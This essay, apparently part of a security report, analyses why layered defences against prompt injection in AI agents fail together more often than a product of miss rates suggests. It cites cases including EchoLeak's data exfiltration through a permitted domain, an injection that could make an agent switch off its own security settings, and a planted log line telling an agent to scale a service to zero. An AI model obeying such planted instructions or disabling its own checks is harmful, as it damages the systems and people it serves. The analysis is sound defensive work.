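Vendors and researchers often recommend several layers of defense, on the reasoning that an attack has to get past all of them. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their individual chances:

P(all miss) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, one detector would miss 1,000, and the two together would miss 100, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

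Now suppose that 800 of the 10,000 attacks read like ordinary workplace notes and fool both detectors. Each detector still misses 1,000 in total, so it misses 200 of the other 9,200. If those misses are independent, both detectors miss about four of the same attacks (9,200 × (200 ÷ 9,200)²). Together the detectors miss about 804 attacks, eight times as many as the formula predicts, although each detector's own miss rate is unchanged. An attacker who knows which style works will use only that style, and the second detector will then stop none of the attacks that the first one misses.

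The correct formula for two layers uses a conditional probability:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

In Anthropic's coding tests, probes cut successful attempts by about two-thirds, so they missed about a third of the attacks that worked on the model. That third is a rough estimate of the last term. A buyer should ask for this miss rate, since the rate for all attacks includes many that the model would have ignored anyway.

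The GitHub assistant that IBM Research tested had a list of permitted commands and a list of forbidden ones, but it skipped the forbidden list whenever a command matched the permitted list. A dangerous command that got past the first check therefore had a 100% chance of getting past the second.

Layers can also share a weakness because of where they run. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined process input and enforce file access limits at the same privilege level. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an injection could, in theory, make OpenClaw change its own settings and turn off its security features one by one. Anthropic's callback has a milder version of the problem. It sends prompts and tool calls to the same customer server, so by default an outage of that server disables both checks.

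Egress control adds more than a second detector does, because the wording of an injection doesn't affect which addresses the proxy allows. If the proxy fails in 5% of cases for unrelated reasons, such as a configuration mistake, the 804 missed attacks fall to about 40. But a skilled attacker may defeat both kinds of control at once. Aim Labs did this with EchoLeak by writing an innocent-looking email and sending the data through a permitted domain.

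Podala Narasimha's design shows how hard it is to be sure that layers are independent. In one example, an attacker plants a log line instructing an agent to shut down a shop's checkout service by reducing its running copies to zero. The attack has to get past an agent that can only read, a rule in the gateway and a rule in Kubernetes, which Podala Narasimha calls "three independent enforcement points". The Kubernetes rule applies even if the agent bypasses the gateway, but both published rules forbid only a reduction to zero. A request to go from 50 copies to one would satisfy both rules and could still overwhelm the service. The only remaining safeguard would be the person who must approve changes to live systems.
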